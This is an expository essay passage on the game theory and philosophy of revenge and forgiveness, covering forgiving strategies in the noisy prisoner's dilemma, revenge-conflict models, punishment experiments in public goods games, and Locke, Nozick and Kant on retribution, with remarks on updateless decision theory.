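According to *Forgiver Triumphs in Alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, the essential requirement for a rule when moves can go wrong is to get back to cooperation quickly without becoming easy to exploit. The simplest approach is generous tit for tat, in which a player answers cooperation with cooperation but randomly lets some defections go unpunished.

How generous can Carol afford to be? Suppose she forgives a defection with probability g. If Dan defects once on purpose, he gains 2 points straight away, because he gets 5 instead of 3. In the next round Carol punishes him with probability 1 − g, and then he gets 0 instead of 3. He therefore expects to lose 3 × (1 − g), which is at least 2 as long as g is no more than one third. If he defects in every round, he averages 5g + 1 × (1 − g), which is no better than the 3 he would get from steady cooperation as long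 as g is no more than one half. Carol has to satisfy both conditions, so she can forgive one defection in three. The general formula, which the political scientist Per Molander worked out in 1985, sets g at the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P), where T, R, P and S are the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy prints this formula but gives the result for these payoffs as 25%, which appears to be a slip.)

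If both players forgive one defection in three, an accident leads to two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. With 1% of moves going wrong, each player averages about 2.97 points a round, compared with 2.25 under ordinary tit for tat. But the threat of retaliation is then only just strong enough to deter defection. If Dan's temptation is slightly larger than Carol thinks, or the game is likely to end soon, he gains by defecting.

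A generous strategy may also need a stricter one to come first. In simulations that Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund published in 1992, populations of simple strategies usually evolved towards constant defection. But if the starting population included a strategy very close to tit for tat, the players using it survived in small numbers and eventually drove out the exploiters. They then declined as players close to generous tit for tat spread.

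Carol and Dan could avoid relying on chance by keeping track of who was at fault. Under contrite tit for tat, which the economist Robert Sugden described in 1986, both players begin in good standing. A player defects only when in good standing and facing someone in bad standing. A player who defects in any other situation loses good standing and regains it by cooperating. After his slip Dan is in bad standing, so he cooperates in round 3 while Carol punishes him by defecting. His cooperation restores his standing, and Carol keeps hers because her defection was permitted, so Dan doesn't retaliate and both cooperate in round 4.

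This way, each player loses only one point over rounds 2 and 3, getting 5 in total instead of 6. *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) finds that generous tit for tat is highly effective against players who have not adapted to mistakes, but that contrite tit for tat is even better at restoring cooperation among players who have. The contrite version works only if Dan agrees that he made the mistake.

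Under a rule called win-stay, lose-shift, or Pavlov, a player repeats their last move after getting 5 or 3 and changes it after getting 1 or 0, regardless of who was at fault. After Dan's slip, he defects again because defecting brought him 5, and Carol, who got 0, switches to defection. Both then get 1, so both switch back to cooperation. But a Pavlov player who meets someone who always defects cooperates every second round, and so averages half a point per round, while steady defection would bring 1. *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* notes that the rule outperforms generous tit for tat but is vulnerable to constant defectors for this reason.

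Limited retaliation fixes the length of the punishment in advance. *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2021) develops it for games with a deadline, in which players can revise their moves at random moments and only the final moves count. If either player departs from the cooperative plan, both defect for a set fraction of the remaining time and then return to the plan, whatever happened in between. The punishment must be long enough to deter, but if it is too severe, the players will find it hard to cooperate again. Hao and colleagues find limited retaliation much more robust than grim trigger, under which players never cooperate again after a single defection.

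The same idea can be tried in the ordinary repeated game, which they don't analyse. Dan gains 2 by cheating, and each round of mutual defection leaves him 2 worse off than cooperation would. One round of punishment at best cancels his gain. Two rounds deter him if the chance of playing another round is always above about 62%, but the longer punishment also makes an honest mistake more harmful.

| Rule that both players follow | Total loss to the pair from one slip |
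|---|---|
| Contrite tit for tat | 2 points |
| Generous tit for tat | 3 points on average |
| Pavlov | 5 points |
| Limited retaliation, two rounds | 9 points |
| Tit for tat | 1 point a round until the next mistake |

### When the players remember different histories

Contrite tit for tat does best in this table, but that result depends on both players knowing what went wrong. Herrera and Kydd argue that states often lack this knowledge. They distinguish mistakes in carrying out a decision, which both sides can recognise afterwards, from divergent perceptions, in which one side believes it cooperated and the other believes the first side defected. For instance, a government fighting rebels may conclude from a large attack that a neighbouring country armed them, when the rebels got their weapons elsewhere.

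Two sides can disagree about who started a conflict even when the facts are not in dispute. Historians broadly agree about the order of events in 1914, but the Allies thought Germany had started the war by invading Belgium, while Germany thought Russia had started it by mobilising. X and Y disagreed about their baselines in the same way. Herrera and Kydd give two further reasons why such accounts differ. Accepting the group's version of the past can be a sign of loyalty to the group, and governments can use a convenient version to avoid blame or reparations.

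In their model, each act of cooperation has some chance of looking like a defection to the other side. Suppose that Carol and Dan both follow contrite tit for tat, and that Dan cooperates in round 2 but Carol thinks he defected. She punishes him in round 3. Dan believes he was in good standing, so he regards her punishment as an unprovoked attack and punishes it in round 4. Carol believes he has now committed a second offence. For the rest of the game, each believes they are in good standing and waits for an apology that the other sees no reason to make, so they alternate defections as they would under ordinary tit for tat.

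Limited retaliation would not help here either. Suppose Carol starts two rounds of punishment for something Dan doesn't believe he did. He cooperates in the first round and takes her defection as the original offence, so he starts his own two rounds of punishment one round after hers. When she returns to cooperation, he is still punishing, and she takes that as a new offence and punishes him again. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and each averages only 2 points a round.

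Herrera and Kydd propose a rule, Don't Look Back in Anger, that ends the quarrel without settling who began it. A player retaliates after being the only one to cooperate, or after seeing two defections in a row, with two exceptions. The player returns to cooperation after two consecutive rounds of mutual defection, or after exploiting the other player in one round and being exploited in the next.

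| Round | Contrite tit for tat (Carol, Dan) | Don't Look Back in Anger (Carol, Dan) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | cooperates, cooperates but Carol sees a defection | the same |
| 3 | defects, cooperates | defects, cooperates |
| 4 | cooperates, defects | cooperates, defects |
| 5 | defects, cooperates | cooperates, cooperates |
| 6 | cooperates, defects | cooperates, cooperates |

By round 5 Carol has taken 5 points at Dan's expense and then lost out to him. She treats the matter as settled, though she still thinks he started it.

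The researchers tested Don't Look Back in Anger in a tournament with eight other strategies, including contrite tit for tat, grim trigger and constant defection. The payoffs were 6, 5, 2 and 1, and each pair of strategies played 50 games of 200 rounds. The researchers then let the more successful strategies spread over 1,000 generations. They repeated this for every combination of rates from 0% to 15% for mistakes in execution and for divergent perceptions. Don't Look Back in Anger became the most common strategy in 230 of the 256 combinations. Tit for two tats, under which a player retaliates only after two defections in a row, won most of the others, mainly where mistakes in execution were rare.

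With both error rates at 10%, two players using contrite tit for tat averaged 2.17 points a round, barely more than the 2 they would have got from constant defection. Two players using Don't Look Back in Anger averaged 3.89. That rule's forgiveness lowered its score against constant defection to 1.67, compared with 1.99 for contrite tit for tat. Don't Look Back in Anger still succeeded, partly because it shared the population with tit for two tats, whose followers soon stop cooperating with constant defectors.

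The tournament is less informative about generosity. Its generous version of tit for tat forgave only 5% of defections, while Molander's formula allows 75% at these payoffs. Forgiving so rarely is almost the same as playing ordinary tit for tat, so the poor result doesn't show that a better-chosen rate of forgiveness would fail. Generous players don't need to agree about what happened, because they forgive at random.

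Herrera and Kydd's real example is relations between the United States and China after the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. China's leaders privately described the protests as a Western attempt to overthrow them. The American government regarded the killing of protesters as an unprovoked attack on people seeking democracy and imposed sanctions. In 1994 President Clinton stopped making China's trade status depend on its human rights record, though neither country had apologised or changed its account of 1989. The case shows that cooperation can resume without agreement about blame. It is weaker evidence that either government was following anything like the winning rule, because the value of trade with China could also explain Clinton's decision. Herrera and Kydd leave open whether such cooperation is shallower than the kind that followed Germany's acceptance of guilt for the Second World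 War.

### Forgiveness chosen in advance

None of this work concerns updateless agents, so applying it to them is an inference. A policy chosen under UDT can include forgiveness. An agent that expected 1% of moves to go wrong, and expected to meet players who reasoned as it did, would prefer generous tit for tat, which scores 2.97 points, to ordinary tit for tat, which scores 2.25.

This depends on foreseeing error. If the agent's starting beliefs leave no room for mistakes, it expects 3 points a round whether both players are generous or both are strict, so it has no reason to be generous. It might even choose a harsher rule as a deterrent. The agents in Kokotajlo's example, which bind themselves after thinking only briefly, could easily overlook the possibility of mistakes. The agent must also allow for errors in its own record of who defected, not just for the other side's mistakes, and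 the rule "punish wrongs" alone gives it no way to act on that doubt. Don't Look Back in Anger does, because it has a player stop retaliating after a certain pattern of moves, whoever was to blame.

Forgiveness is also worth less when few rounds remain, and after a nuclear false alarm there may be none. In the two-move cheating game, if B forgave one offence in three, A would have nothing to lose by cheating, and B would gain no later cooperation by forgiving.

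If the game continues, one forgiving player is enough to end a cycle of retaliation. If Carol forgives one defection in three and Dan strictly follows tit for tat, an accidental defection by Dan leads to four retaliations on average before they cooperate again, compared with two if both forgave at that rate. Carol's policy works even if Dan hasn't adopted it and doesn't know what it is, whereas X and Y could avoid their war only if their separate commitments happened to be compatible.

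## When the punished can strike back: conflict models and laboratory games

Dan might never start a quarrel with Carol if he expects her to hit back, but once they are quarrelling, she can end it by forgiving him. In the cheating game, B had to estimate v, the chance that someone she punished would take revenge, and so far v has been an invented number. Economists have modelled how hard people fight when both sides want revenge, and have run experiments in which players can fine one another real money and be fined in return.

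### Two factions that want revenge

Amegashie and Runkel (2008), in *The Paradoxes of Revenge in Conflicts*, describe two factions that fight endlessly over a resource, such as land. At every moment each faction chooses how much effort to put into the fighting. Effort x reduces its payoff by cx²/2, and its chance of winning is one half plus η times the difference between its effort and the other side's. Winning brings the land, worth v, and the satisfaction of revenge, worth αs, where s is the damage the faction has suffered so far and α is its appetite for revenge. The damage grows as the other side fights, and fades at a rate δ as people rebuild and forget.

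Let c be 100, v 500, η 1 and δ 0.3. If neither faction cares about revenge, each raises its effort to 5, the point beyond which more effort isn't worthwhile. Suppose instead that both have an appetite for revenge of 15 and follow open-loop plans, meaning that each fixes its whole schedule of effort in advance and takes the other's schedule as given. Both then end up at an effort of 10, because the damage each side does makes winning more valuable to the other.

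With open-loop plans, the fighting settles down only if

δ × √(c₁ × c₂) > η × α,

where c₁ and c₂ are the two factions' costs. On these figures α has to be below 30. Above that, new damage feeds the desire for revenge faster than the old damage fades, and the fighting grows without limit. Unequal strength makes this more likely. If one faction's c is 20 and the other's is 180, the limit on α falls from 30 to 18, because the stronger side does so much damage that the weaker one fights back hard despite the cost.

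In a closed-loop plan, a faction's effort at each moment depends on the damage done so far. Each faction must consider that hitting harder today will make its opponent fight harder tomorrow, which would reduce the faction's own chance of winning. Amegashie and Runkel call this the self-deterrence effect. The opponent's reply also has an opposite effect, because it would give the faction more to avenge and so make a later victory more satisfying.

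Their numerical example sets α at 200, a value at which open-loop plans lead to endless escalation. With closed-loop plans, they report three stable outcomes, with efforts of about 0.07, 0.16 and 8.1. In the first two, factions that want revenge put far less effort into fighting than the 5 they would choose if they didn't want revenge.

But these figures appear to be wrong, because the equations behind them divide δ by c in places where δ should stand alone. Correcting this leaves one stable outcome of the kind sought, with an effort of about 6.5. The fighting still settles down, which it would not do under open-loop plans, but at a higher level than without revenge. The paradox does appear if the land is worth 1,000, since effort is then about 7.3 with revenge and 10 without. Amegashie and Runkel (2012), in *The Paradox of Revenge in Conflicts*, also find examples of the paradox in a simpler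 two-period game.

The 2008 example has another weakness. At an effort of 5, each faction spends 1,250 for an even chance of land worth 500. It would do better to give up, but the formula would then put its chance of winning far below zero. Amegashie and Runkel assume that efforts never differ by so much, which rules out giving up, an option that real factions have.

The open-loop plan resembles a precommitment. Amegashie and Runkel say that it suits factions able to bind themselves to a course of action, and that strong emotion may bind them. But unlike a retributive commitment, it has the faction hit just as hard whatever its opponent does, so the opponent gains nothing by holding back. B's policy of punishing cheats responds to what A does, as a closed-loop plan would. However, B punishes at a loss, while a faction on a closed-loop plan always finds its effort worthwhile when the time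 comes, because it enjoys revenge. The model therefore suggests that a rule for responding can restrain an opponent who foresees the response, which a fixed course of attack cannot do.

Real conflicts provide less clear evidence of self-deterrence. Amegashie and Runkel suggest that it may have helped to calm Northern Ireland and end the Cold War, but they don't test this. They also discuss Jaeger and Paserman's study of deaths in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between September 2000 and January 2005. Palestinian violence predicted Israeli violence but not vice versa, and the study found no sign that either side's attacks deterred the other. Palestinian groups may have varied the timing of their attacks to be unpredictable, which would hide any desire for revenge from the statistics. Amegashie and Runkel propose instead that Israeli border closures made it harder for Palestinians to act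 on that desire. However, Jaeger and Paserman allowed for Israeli vigilance and still found no Palestinian response to Israeli violence.

### Limits on how much to repay

Many societies have had rules about how much revenge a victim may take, the best known being "an eye for an eye". Fon and Parisi compare two such rules in *Revenge and Retaliation*. Two people each choose how much harm to do, from 0 to 1. The more aggressive person gains b from each unit of harm they do, and the less aggressive one gains c. Suffering a level of harm s reduces the victim's payoff by a × s². Suppose a = 10, b = 8 and c = 6.

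If nothing limits revenge, each side gains by doing as much harm as possible, whatever the other does. Both therefore choose the maximum, 1, and end up worse off than if neither had attacked. Under proportional retaliation, victims choose how much harm to do in return. If they do more than they suffered, the first attacker may inflict the difference, and the exchange then ends. Under fixed retaliation, victims may do at most as much harm as they suffered, and the first attacker cannot respond.

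| Rule | Harm done by each | Payoff to the more aggressive | Payoff to the less aggressive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 1 | −2 | −4 | −6 |
| Proportional, whoever attacks first | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed, the more aggressive attacks first | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Fixed, the less aggressive attacks first | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

Both rules restrain the first attack, because an attacker who knows that all the harm will come back chooses s = 0.4, which maximizes 8s − 10s². The two rules also produce the same total, slightly below the highest possible 2.5. Whoever attacks first sets the level of violence under the fixed rule, but under the proportional rule the more aggressive person always sets it, because they will retaliate up to 0.4 even against a small attack and accept the difference in return.

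If the two people differ enough, the proportional rule can prevent an attack. If c is 3 instead of 6, for example, the less aggressive person would lose 0.4 by starting a fight under the proportional rule but gain about 0.2 under the fixed rule. In general, the proportional rule keeps the less aggressive person from attacking if c is less than half of b. It never keeps the more aggressive person from attacking, though it limits the harm.

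These results depend on assumptions that make a feud unlikely. Everyone in the model enjoys retaliating, so nobody is reluctant, as the shopkeeper was, to spend $200 for nothing. Both people agree on what counts as equal harm, which the finger-pressers in *Two Eyes for an Eye* could not judge even when they tried. And under the proportional rule, someone who has retaliated too much accepts the reply and stops. Fon and Parisi acknowledge that, historically, an accident or a disagreement about fair retaliation could set off a spiral of violence. They add that the fixed rule came to require witnesses and an official to supervise the revenge.

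### Punishers who hold back

The conflict models begin with an attack, so discouraging the first strike is good. But the first strike can also be a punishment that deters misconduct, and fear of revenge may discourage that punishment too.

Experimenters usually study this with a public goods game. In the standard version, each of four players receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each player, so a contributor loses 0.6 on each token while the group as a whole gains 0.6. Contributions usually start at around half of what players have and then decline. Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter found that contributions were much higher when players could pay to fine one another after seeing who had contributed.

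*Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a third stage in which players could fine those who had just fined them. At Royal Holloway, University of London, 84 participants played ten rounds under each set of rules. Each punishment point removed 10% of the target's first-stage earnings, and the punisher had to pay for it.

In the sessions that formed new groups each round, contributions averaged 3.6 tokens without fines and about 5.0 with fines and counter-fines. (The working paper gives 3.8 instead of 5.0, which doesn't match its own session averages.) In a control session where players could fine but not strike back, contributions averaged 10.4. That session had only 12 people, who contributed an unusually high 6.9 even without fines, so the comparison probably exaggerates the effect of counter-punishment.

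Players in the counter-punishment sessions used only 136 of 1,080 opportunities to fine someone, and the target retaliated in a quarter of those cases. About 55% of the targets who retaliated returned exactly as many points as they had received, and 13% returned more. Most fines went unanswered, but Nikiforakis (2008) concludes in the published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, that cooperators were less willing to punish free-riders when free-riders could retaliate. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did when nobody could punish.

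A second chance to punish can also support cooperation, because players can fine those who failed to fine a free-rider. Denant-Boemont, Masclet and Noussair (2007) compared this with the effect of revenge in *Punishment, counterpunishment and sanction enforcement in a social dilemma experiment*. They had 120 students in Rennes play 20 periods in fixed groups of four, with six groups for each of five versions of the game. One version had a single round of fines. Three had a second round, and differed in whether players learned who had fined them, who had fined everyone else, or both. The fifth had five rounds of fines, and players saw everything.

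Players avenged fines, and contributions fell as a result. They also fined people who had failed to punish others, but this raised contributions by less than revenge lowered them. With five rounds, contributions and earnings were lower than with one. Players even earned less than the 20 tokens a period they would have kept if nobody had contributed or fined anyone.

*I Dare You to Punish Me* (Fehl, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2012) describes a 2011 experiment by Nikiforakis and Dirk Engelmann in which players decided how long the punishing would go on. Another round followed as long as someone had punished in the previous one and still had money to spend. Players could spend everything they had left on one fine, so retaliation could be severe. Most players avoided feuds by not punishing, and only about 7% of groups reached enough rounds for a feud to be possible. In a few cases, retaliation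 stopped because players could no longer afford it.

### How laboratory feuds began and ended

Fehl and colleagues observed many more feuds in their own experiment. They gave 96 biology students €20 each and had them play three periods of a public goods game in groups of four. In each period players chose whether to contribute €1, and five rounds of fines followed. A punisher could spend up to €1 on a fine, which took three times that amount from the target. Everyone saw who had fined whom, but the researchers did not announce how many rounds there would be. Another 42 students played five periods of a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, also with five rounds of fines per period. Nobody met the same person in a later period.

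The researchers counted a vendetta whenever one player fined another, the second fined the first in the next round, and the first then fined the second again.

| | Groups of four | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Vendettas | 71 | 12 |
| Vendettas per group or pair in each period | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Average length in rounds | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Share that lasted until the final round | 46% | 58% |

Every vendetta had to last three to five rounds, so the average lengths aren't very informative. The last row is more useful because it shows that about half of the vendettas ended only when the experiment gave the players no further chance to punish.

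In the groups, a fine was less likely to start a vendetta when the target had earned it. When a contributor fined someone who had not contributed, a vendetta followed 23% of the time. Other first-round fines, such as those that free-riders imposed on contributors, led to vendettas about half the time. This fits the earlier point about baselines, since people were less likely to treat a punishment as a new wrong when they had plainly broken the rule themselves. But deserved fines were so common that they still led to roughly two in five of the vendettas that began in the first round.

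Fighting was expensive. Players in the groups finished with €13.41 on average, but they would all have kept their €20 if nobody had contributed or punished. Those who took part in a vendetta averaged €10.44, compared with €17.05 for those who never did.

Some players seem to have foreseen this. Once they had played one period and could guess when the next would end, about ten of the 96 saved up for the last round and then spent heavily on fines, when nobody could retaliate. Many of those fines were revenge for something that had happened several rounds earlier, so fear of retaliation had delayed these players' revenge but not prevented it.

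The share of players who contributed nevertheless rose from 48% to 72% over the three periods. Fehl and colleagues think this happened because the first round of fines fell mainly on free-riders. The rise seems to conflict with what Nikiforakis found, but the two games differed. Nikiforakis ran ten periods, let people contribute any part of their 20 tokens, and allowed only those who had been fined to strike back. Fehl and colleagues also had no comparison group in which players were safe from retaliation, so contributions might have risen even faster without it.

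The experiments suggest that people are less likely to strike first when they expect revenge, at least where a reply could be ruinous, as in the 2011 game. But the expectation of revenge also deters people who would otherwise have punished free-riders. When it fails to deter a first strike, players often keep fighting until the rules stop them or they run out of money.

They also give B some idea of v, but she can't use their figures directly. In Nikiforakis's experiment, targets retaliated against 25% of individual fines. Fehl and colleagues instead report the share of punishers who retaliated at some point in a period, which fell from 80% in the first period to 42% in the third. And as the cheating game showed, people who cheat a known punisher may be more vengeful than average.

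### Resolutions that nobody could see

Players in these games could not bind themselves to punish, and they could not tell in advance who had resolved to avenge every fine and who would let them all pass. Nikiforakis gave players new identifying numbers each round so that they could not build a reputation, and Fehl and colleagues did not tell players how new group members had behaved before.

A retributive commitment can deter only people who know about it. In the cheating game, a player whose policy others can't see cannot lower p1, the chance that someone cheats a punisher, before the first move. The players who held back from punishing must have been guessing how people in general react. The results are therefore good evidence about ordinary people who can't commit themselves, but they don't test whether two players who could read each other's policies would avoid a feud or be locked into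 one.

Players can announce that they will punish others without being committed to doing it. In *Threat and Punishment in Public Good Experiments* (Masclet, Noussair and Villeval, 2013), players could threaten to punish low contributors before the game began, but they didn't have to carry out their threats. To test a real commitment, an experimenter would have to let players submit a rule that a computer then enforced, and show that rule to the other players before they chose.

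### Revenge and forgiveness as evolved systems

People in these experiments gave up money to take revenge on strangers they would never meet again, even though this deterred nobody from cheating them later. McCullough, Kurzban and Tabak, in *Cognitive systems for revenge and forgiveness* (2013), argue that revenge evolved because it deterred people from harming the avenger again. They compare the desire for revenge to coughing, which is unpleasant but is part of how a healthy body defends itself. Many psychologists, they note, have instead treated this desire as a disorder and forgiveness as the cure. They also note that it is a causal factor in 10% to 20% of homicides worldwide.

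Their account uses the welfare tradeoff ratio, which measures how much one person values another's welfare. Someone with a ratio of 1:2 towards you values your welfare half as much as their own, and would take a benefit of 1 even if you lost 2 as a result. Someone with a ratio of zero would accept any loss to you for the smallest gain. People form expectations about how much regard a friend, a parent or a stranger should have for them. When someone shows them less regard than they expected, the revenge system motivates them to retaliate, which teaches the offender to expect harm in return for such treatment.

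Revenge can work without making the offender any fonder of the victim. McCullough and colleagues distinguish regard that depends on the victim being able to find out and respond from regard that a person would show anyway, as parents do towards their children. Revenge affects the first kind. An employee who fears a co-worker, for example, may treat him carefully at work and insult him in private. On this account, accidents should not provoke revenge, because they are not evidence of how much the other person cares. So Carol should let Dan's slip pass if she recognises that it was an accident.

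Even when revenge works, the avenger can lose a useful relationship. McCullough and colleagues propose that people therefore have a second system, for forgiveness, which inhibits revenge and prompts them to show goodwill towards the offender. This system depends on estimates of the risk that the offender will exploit them again and the future value of the relationship. Carol's calculation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma included something like the relationship's future value, because letting a slip pass was worthwhile only if the game was likely enough to continue.

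The evidence that punishment reforms its targets is weaker than it looks, which is a problem for this account. The review *Punishment* argues that much of it is correlational. People who contribute more after a fine may only be following a rise in the rest of their group's contributions. Bone, Wallace and colleagues (2015), in *The Effect of Power Asymmetries on Cooperation and Punishment*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma between strong and weak players. Defectors were most likely to start cooperating if their partner had cooperated, and punishing them as well did not help further. In some circumstances it made them more likely to defect again and retaliate. This is evidence against the idea that revenge teaches the offender, but it leaves open whether revenge deters onlookers, which McCullough and colleagues also list as one of its functions.

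The account also implies that revenge meant to deter can provoke retaliation, because the person who suffers it has a revenge system too. If he thinks he did nothing wrong, he will take the punishment as a sign that the avenger has too little regard for him, and will want to correct that by retaliating. Forgiveness could stop him, but only if he values the relationship and no longer expects to be exploited. Strangers who will never meet again have the least reason to forgive each other. This may help explain the many vendettas in the groups of four, although the pairs in the same experiment were also strangers who would never meet again, and they seldom fought.

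## A right to punish without a common judge: Locke, Nozick and blood feuds

In his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690), the philosopher John Locke describes a "state of nature" in which people live together with no government above them. A moral law forbids them to harm one another, and Locke argues that this law would be useless if nobody could enforce it. Since nobody in the state of nature has authority over anyone else, he concludes that everyone may punish those who break the law, bystanders as well as victims. He admits that this is a "strange doctrine", but points out that kings punish foreigners who never agreed to obey them.

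Locke says that punishers may go only as far as "calm reason and conscience" dictate. Rosebury (2009), in *Private Revenge and its Relation to Punishment*, takes this to mean that punishers serve the law and aren't relieving their own feelings. Locke wants punishment to repair the damage and deter further crimes, so it should be severe enough to make the crime a bad bargain. The shopkeeper's pursuit, which left the thief $300 worse off, could easily be more severe than that requires. For example, if victims catch half of all thieves who take $50, any penalty that leaves a caught thief more than $50 worse off makes theft a bad bargain on average.

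Locke nevertheless expects disorder, because people would be judging their own cases. He thinks they would favour themselves and their friends, punish too much when angry, and neglect wrongs done to others. Strong offenders would also resist, making it dangerous to punish them. His remedy is a government with settled laws, impartial judges and the power to carry out their sentences. An absolute king isn't enough, since he would still judge his own quarrels with his subjects.

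Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), explains how this excess turns into a feud. In the state of nature, people who are punished more than they deserve have been wronged, and they may punish that wrong. Suppose A commits an offence against B that deserves a punishment of 10, but B overestimates the harm and imposes 12. A could now fairly claim 2 in return. But A thinks his offence deserved only 8 and that B's punishment came to 14, so he takes 6. B believes she gave A exactly what he deserved, so she treats all 6 as a new crime.

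Nozick also thinks that neither side can securely end such a feud. A may announce that he will take no more revenge, but B can relax only if she knows that he no longer feels entitled to any. Otherwise he may strike when a good opportunity comes. According to Nozick, no attempt by A to bind himself would reassure B enough, and an unspoken truce would also be unstable. Two governments that followed Don't Look Back in Anger would face this problem, since each would resume cooperating while still believing that the other had started the quarrel.

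### Kant's last murderer

Locke's punishers aim to prevent harm, whereas retributivists think wrongdoers should suffer even when their suffering prevents nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) defines retributivism by three principles. People who commit serious wrongs deserve punishment in proportion to what they did. It is good in itself if a legitimate punisher gives them what they deserve. It is wrong to punish innocent people intentionally, or to punish guilty people much more than they deserve.

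Immanuel Kant imagined an island whose people agree to dissolve their society and scatter across the world. He says they must first execute the last murderer in their prison, "so that everyone will duly receive what his actions are worth". Kant thinks they have this duty even though the execution can't protect a society that is about to disappear. The islanders are in the same position as the shopkeeper whose shop closes tomorrow.

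Islanders who followed UDT might also execute him, but only if a calculation came out the right way. Suppose everyone has known the departure date for a year. If the islanders plan to free whoever is in prison on that date, anyone planning a murder has a reason to wait until the last few weeks. Let m0 be the number of murders in those weeks under a lenient policy, and m1 the number under a strict one. If the islanders want as few deaths as possible and count a murderer's life like any other, the strict policy is better when

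2 × m1 < m0,

because each murder then leads to a second death. The strict policy must therefore prevent more than half of the late murders. If the islanders expected it to do so, they carry out the last execution even though it can't prevent any more.

Suppose that a volcano forces them to leave without warning. No murderer could have counted on that, so a policy of executing prisoners before an evacuation would have deterred nobody. The islanders who follow UDT let the man go, while Kant's islanders still execute him.

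| Situation | Retributivist | UDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone knew the departure date, and strictness prevents most late murders | Execute | Execute |
| A volcano forces a sudden departure | Execute | Let him go |
| Killing the murderer's innocent brother would deter more murders | Never | Depends on how much it values the brother's life |
| A cheated B before she had made any commitment | Punish | No reason to, on the commitment reading |

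The innocent brother matters because avengers in blood feuds sometimes attack a killer's relatives. UDT is a rule for choosing and doesn't specify what to value, so a UDT agent that cared only about its own losses could threaten anyone whose suffering would be a useful deterrent, which retributivism forbids outright.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another case, in which a judge can deter crime without punishing anyone. A rapist has become too ill to offend again. The judge could send him to live pleasantly on a tropical island if he regularly puts on prison clothes for videos meant to frighten others. If nobody discovers the trick, the videos could deter crime as well as a real sentence. Many people still feel some reason to punish him more harshly. A UDT agent would prefer the trick, as Kavka's superpower would prefer a successful bluff, unless potential offenders could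 predict the trick.

The philosopher Warren Quinn took a position between these views. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that threatening people with punishment is rational, and that this makes the punishment itself rational. Gauthier once defended nuclear retaliation in much the same way, and Quinn's argument faces an objection similar to Vorobej's, that the reasons for a threat disappear when the threat fails.

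Retributivists avoid this objection because they think it is good in itself that a murderer gets what he deserves, so for them the last execution achieves something. Someone with those values could follow CDT and still execute the murderer, just as MacIntosh's agent retaliates because he now wants to. Retributivism is a view about what is good or required, so an agent could combine it with UDT, which is a view about how to choose.

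In a feud, though, Kant's version is more dangerous, because it makes punishment a duty whatever reprisals may follow. UDT allows leniency when punishment would provoke reprisals, and so do retributivists who treat desert as one consideration among several.

Mistakes can also set two retributivists against each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who punish on good enough evidence act permissibly even if they unknowingly punish someone innocent, although they still wrong that person. For example, B might have strong evidence that A robbed her, and punish him. If A is innocent and has no sign that she made an honest mistake, he has strong evidence that she attacked him without cause, and he might punish her in turn. Each would then have wronged the other despite acting on strong evidence.

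### Retribution and revenge

Retributivists usually insist that they aren't defending revenge. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick listed five differences between the two. Retribution is for a wrong, while people can take revenge for a mere slight. The seriousness of the wrong limits retribution, but revenge need have no limit. Revenge is personal, whereas a retributive punisher needs no tie to the victim. Avengers enjoy the other person's suffering, while retributive punishers may feel nothing, or may be pleased to see justice done. Finally, retribution commits the punisher to general principles that also apply to similar cases.

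Rosebury finds most of this convincing but thinks Nozick is wrong about pleasure. A woman might kill her child's murderer because she can't bear his continued existence, and take no pleasure in it, but it would still be revenge. Rosebury defines revenge more broadly, as deliberately injuring someone out of resentment for an injury they did to the avenger or to someone else. Revenge in this sense can be perfectly proportionate, as in his example of the Laurel and Hardy film *Tit for Tat*. Two shopkeepers in the film take turns damaging each other's goods and premises, so proportion alone evidently doesn't end a quarrel.

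Rosebury also argues that a pure retributivist can't explain why proportionate private revenge is wrong. In his example, Dave punches him in the face for no good reason, and he punches Dave back equally hard. Dave can't complain, because he broke the rule he would have to appeal to. If Dave also deserves to suffer, and somebody therefore has a duty to punish him, the retributivist has to explain why the victim shouldn't do it. The objection that avengers tend to go too far doesn't apply, because the second punch was no harder than the first. There are other good reasons against private revenge, such as that it provokes more revenge or that everyone is better off if only the state punishes, but they concern consequences rather than what Dave deserves.

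I think Rosebury is right. The retributivist principle quoted above requires a "legitimate punisher", but that restates the restriction without giving a reason for it. Locke can give a reason, because he thinks people can transfer their right to punish to a government that will use it better.

### Limits that serve the punisher's own interest

An agent that doesn't care about justice could still have reasons to adopt some of the limits on retribution when it chooses a retributive commitment. Suppose B loses 10 if A cheats her, and another 20 if he takes revenge for being punished. If she commits to a mild punishment, there is a 20% chance that he cheats. She then loses 2 by punishing him, and there is a 10% chance that he takes revenge. Her expected loss is 0.2 × (10 + 2 + 0.1 × 20), or 2.8. If she commits to a harsh punishment, the chance that he cheats falls to 10%, but she loses 4 by punishing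 him, and the chance of revenge rises to 90%. Her expected loss is 0.1 × (10 + 4 + 0.9 × 20), or 3.2. The mild punishment is better for her even though it is less likely to deter A.

This gives B a reason to keep punishment within limits that A will accept, which may be tighter than the ones she thinks fair. If she underestimates her own force, as participants pressing on each other's fingers did in *Two Eyes for an Eye*, she should aim for less than what feels equal. Her reason is also weaker than a retributivist's. If harsher punishment provoked no extra revenge and was no worse for her in other ways, she would have no reason of her own to stop at what A deserved.

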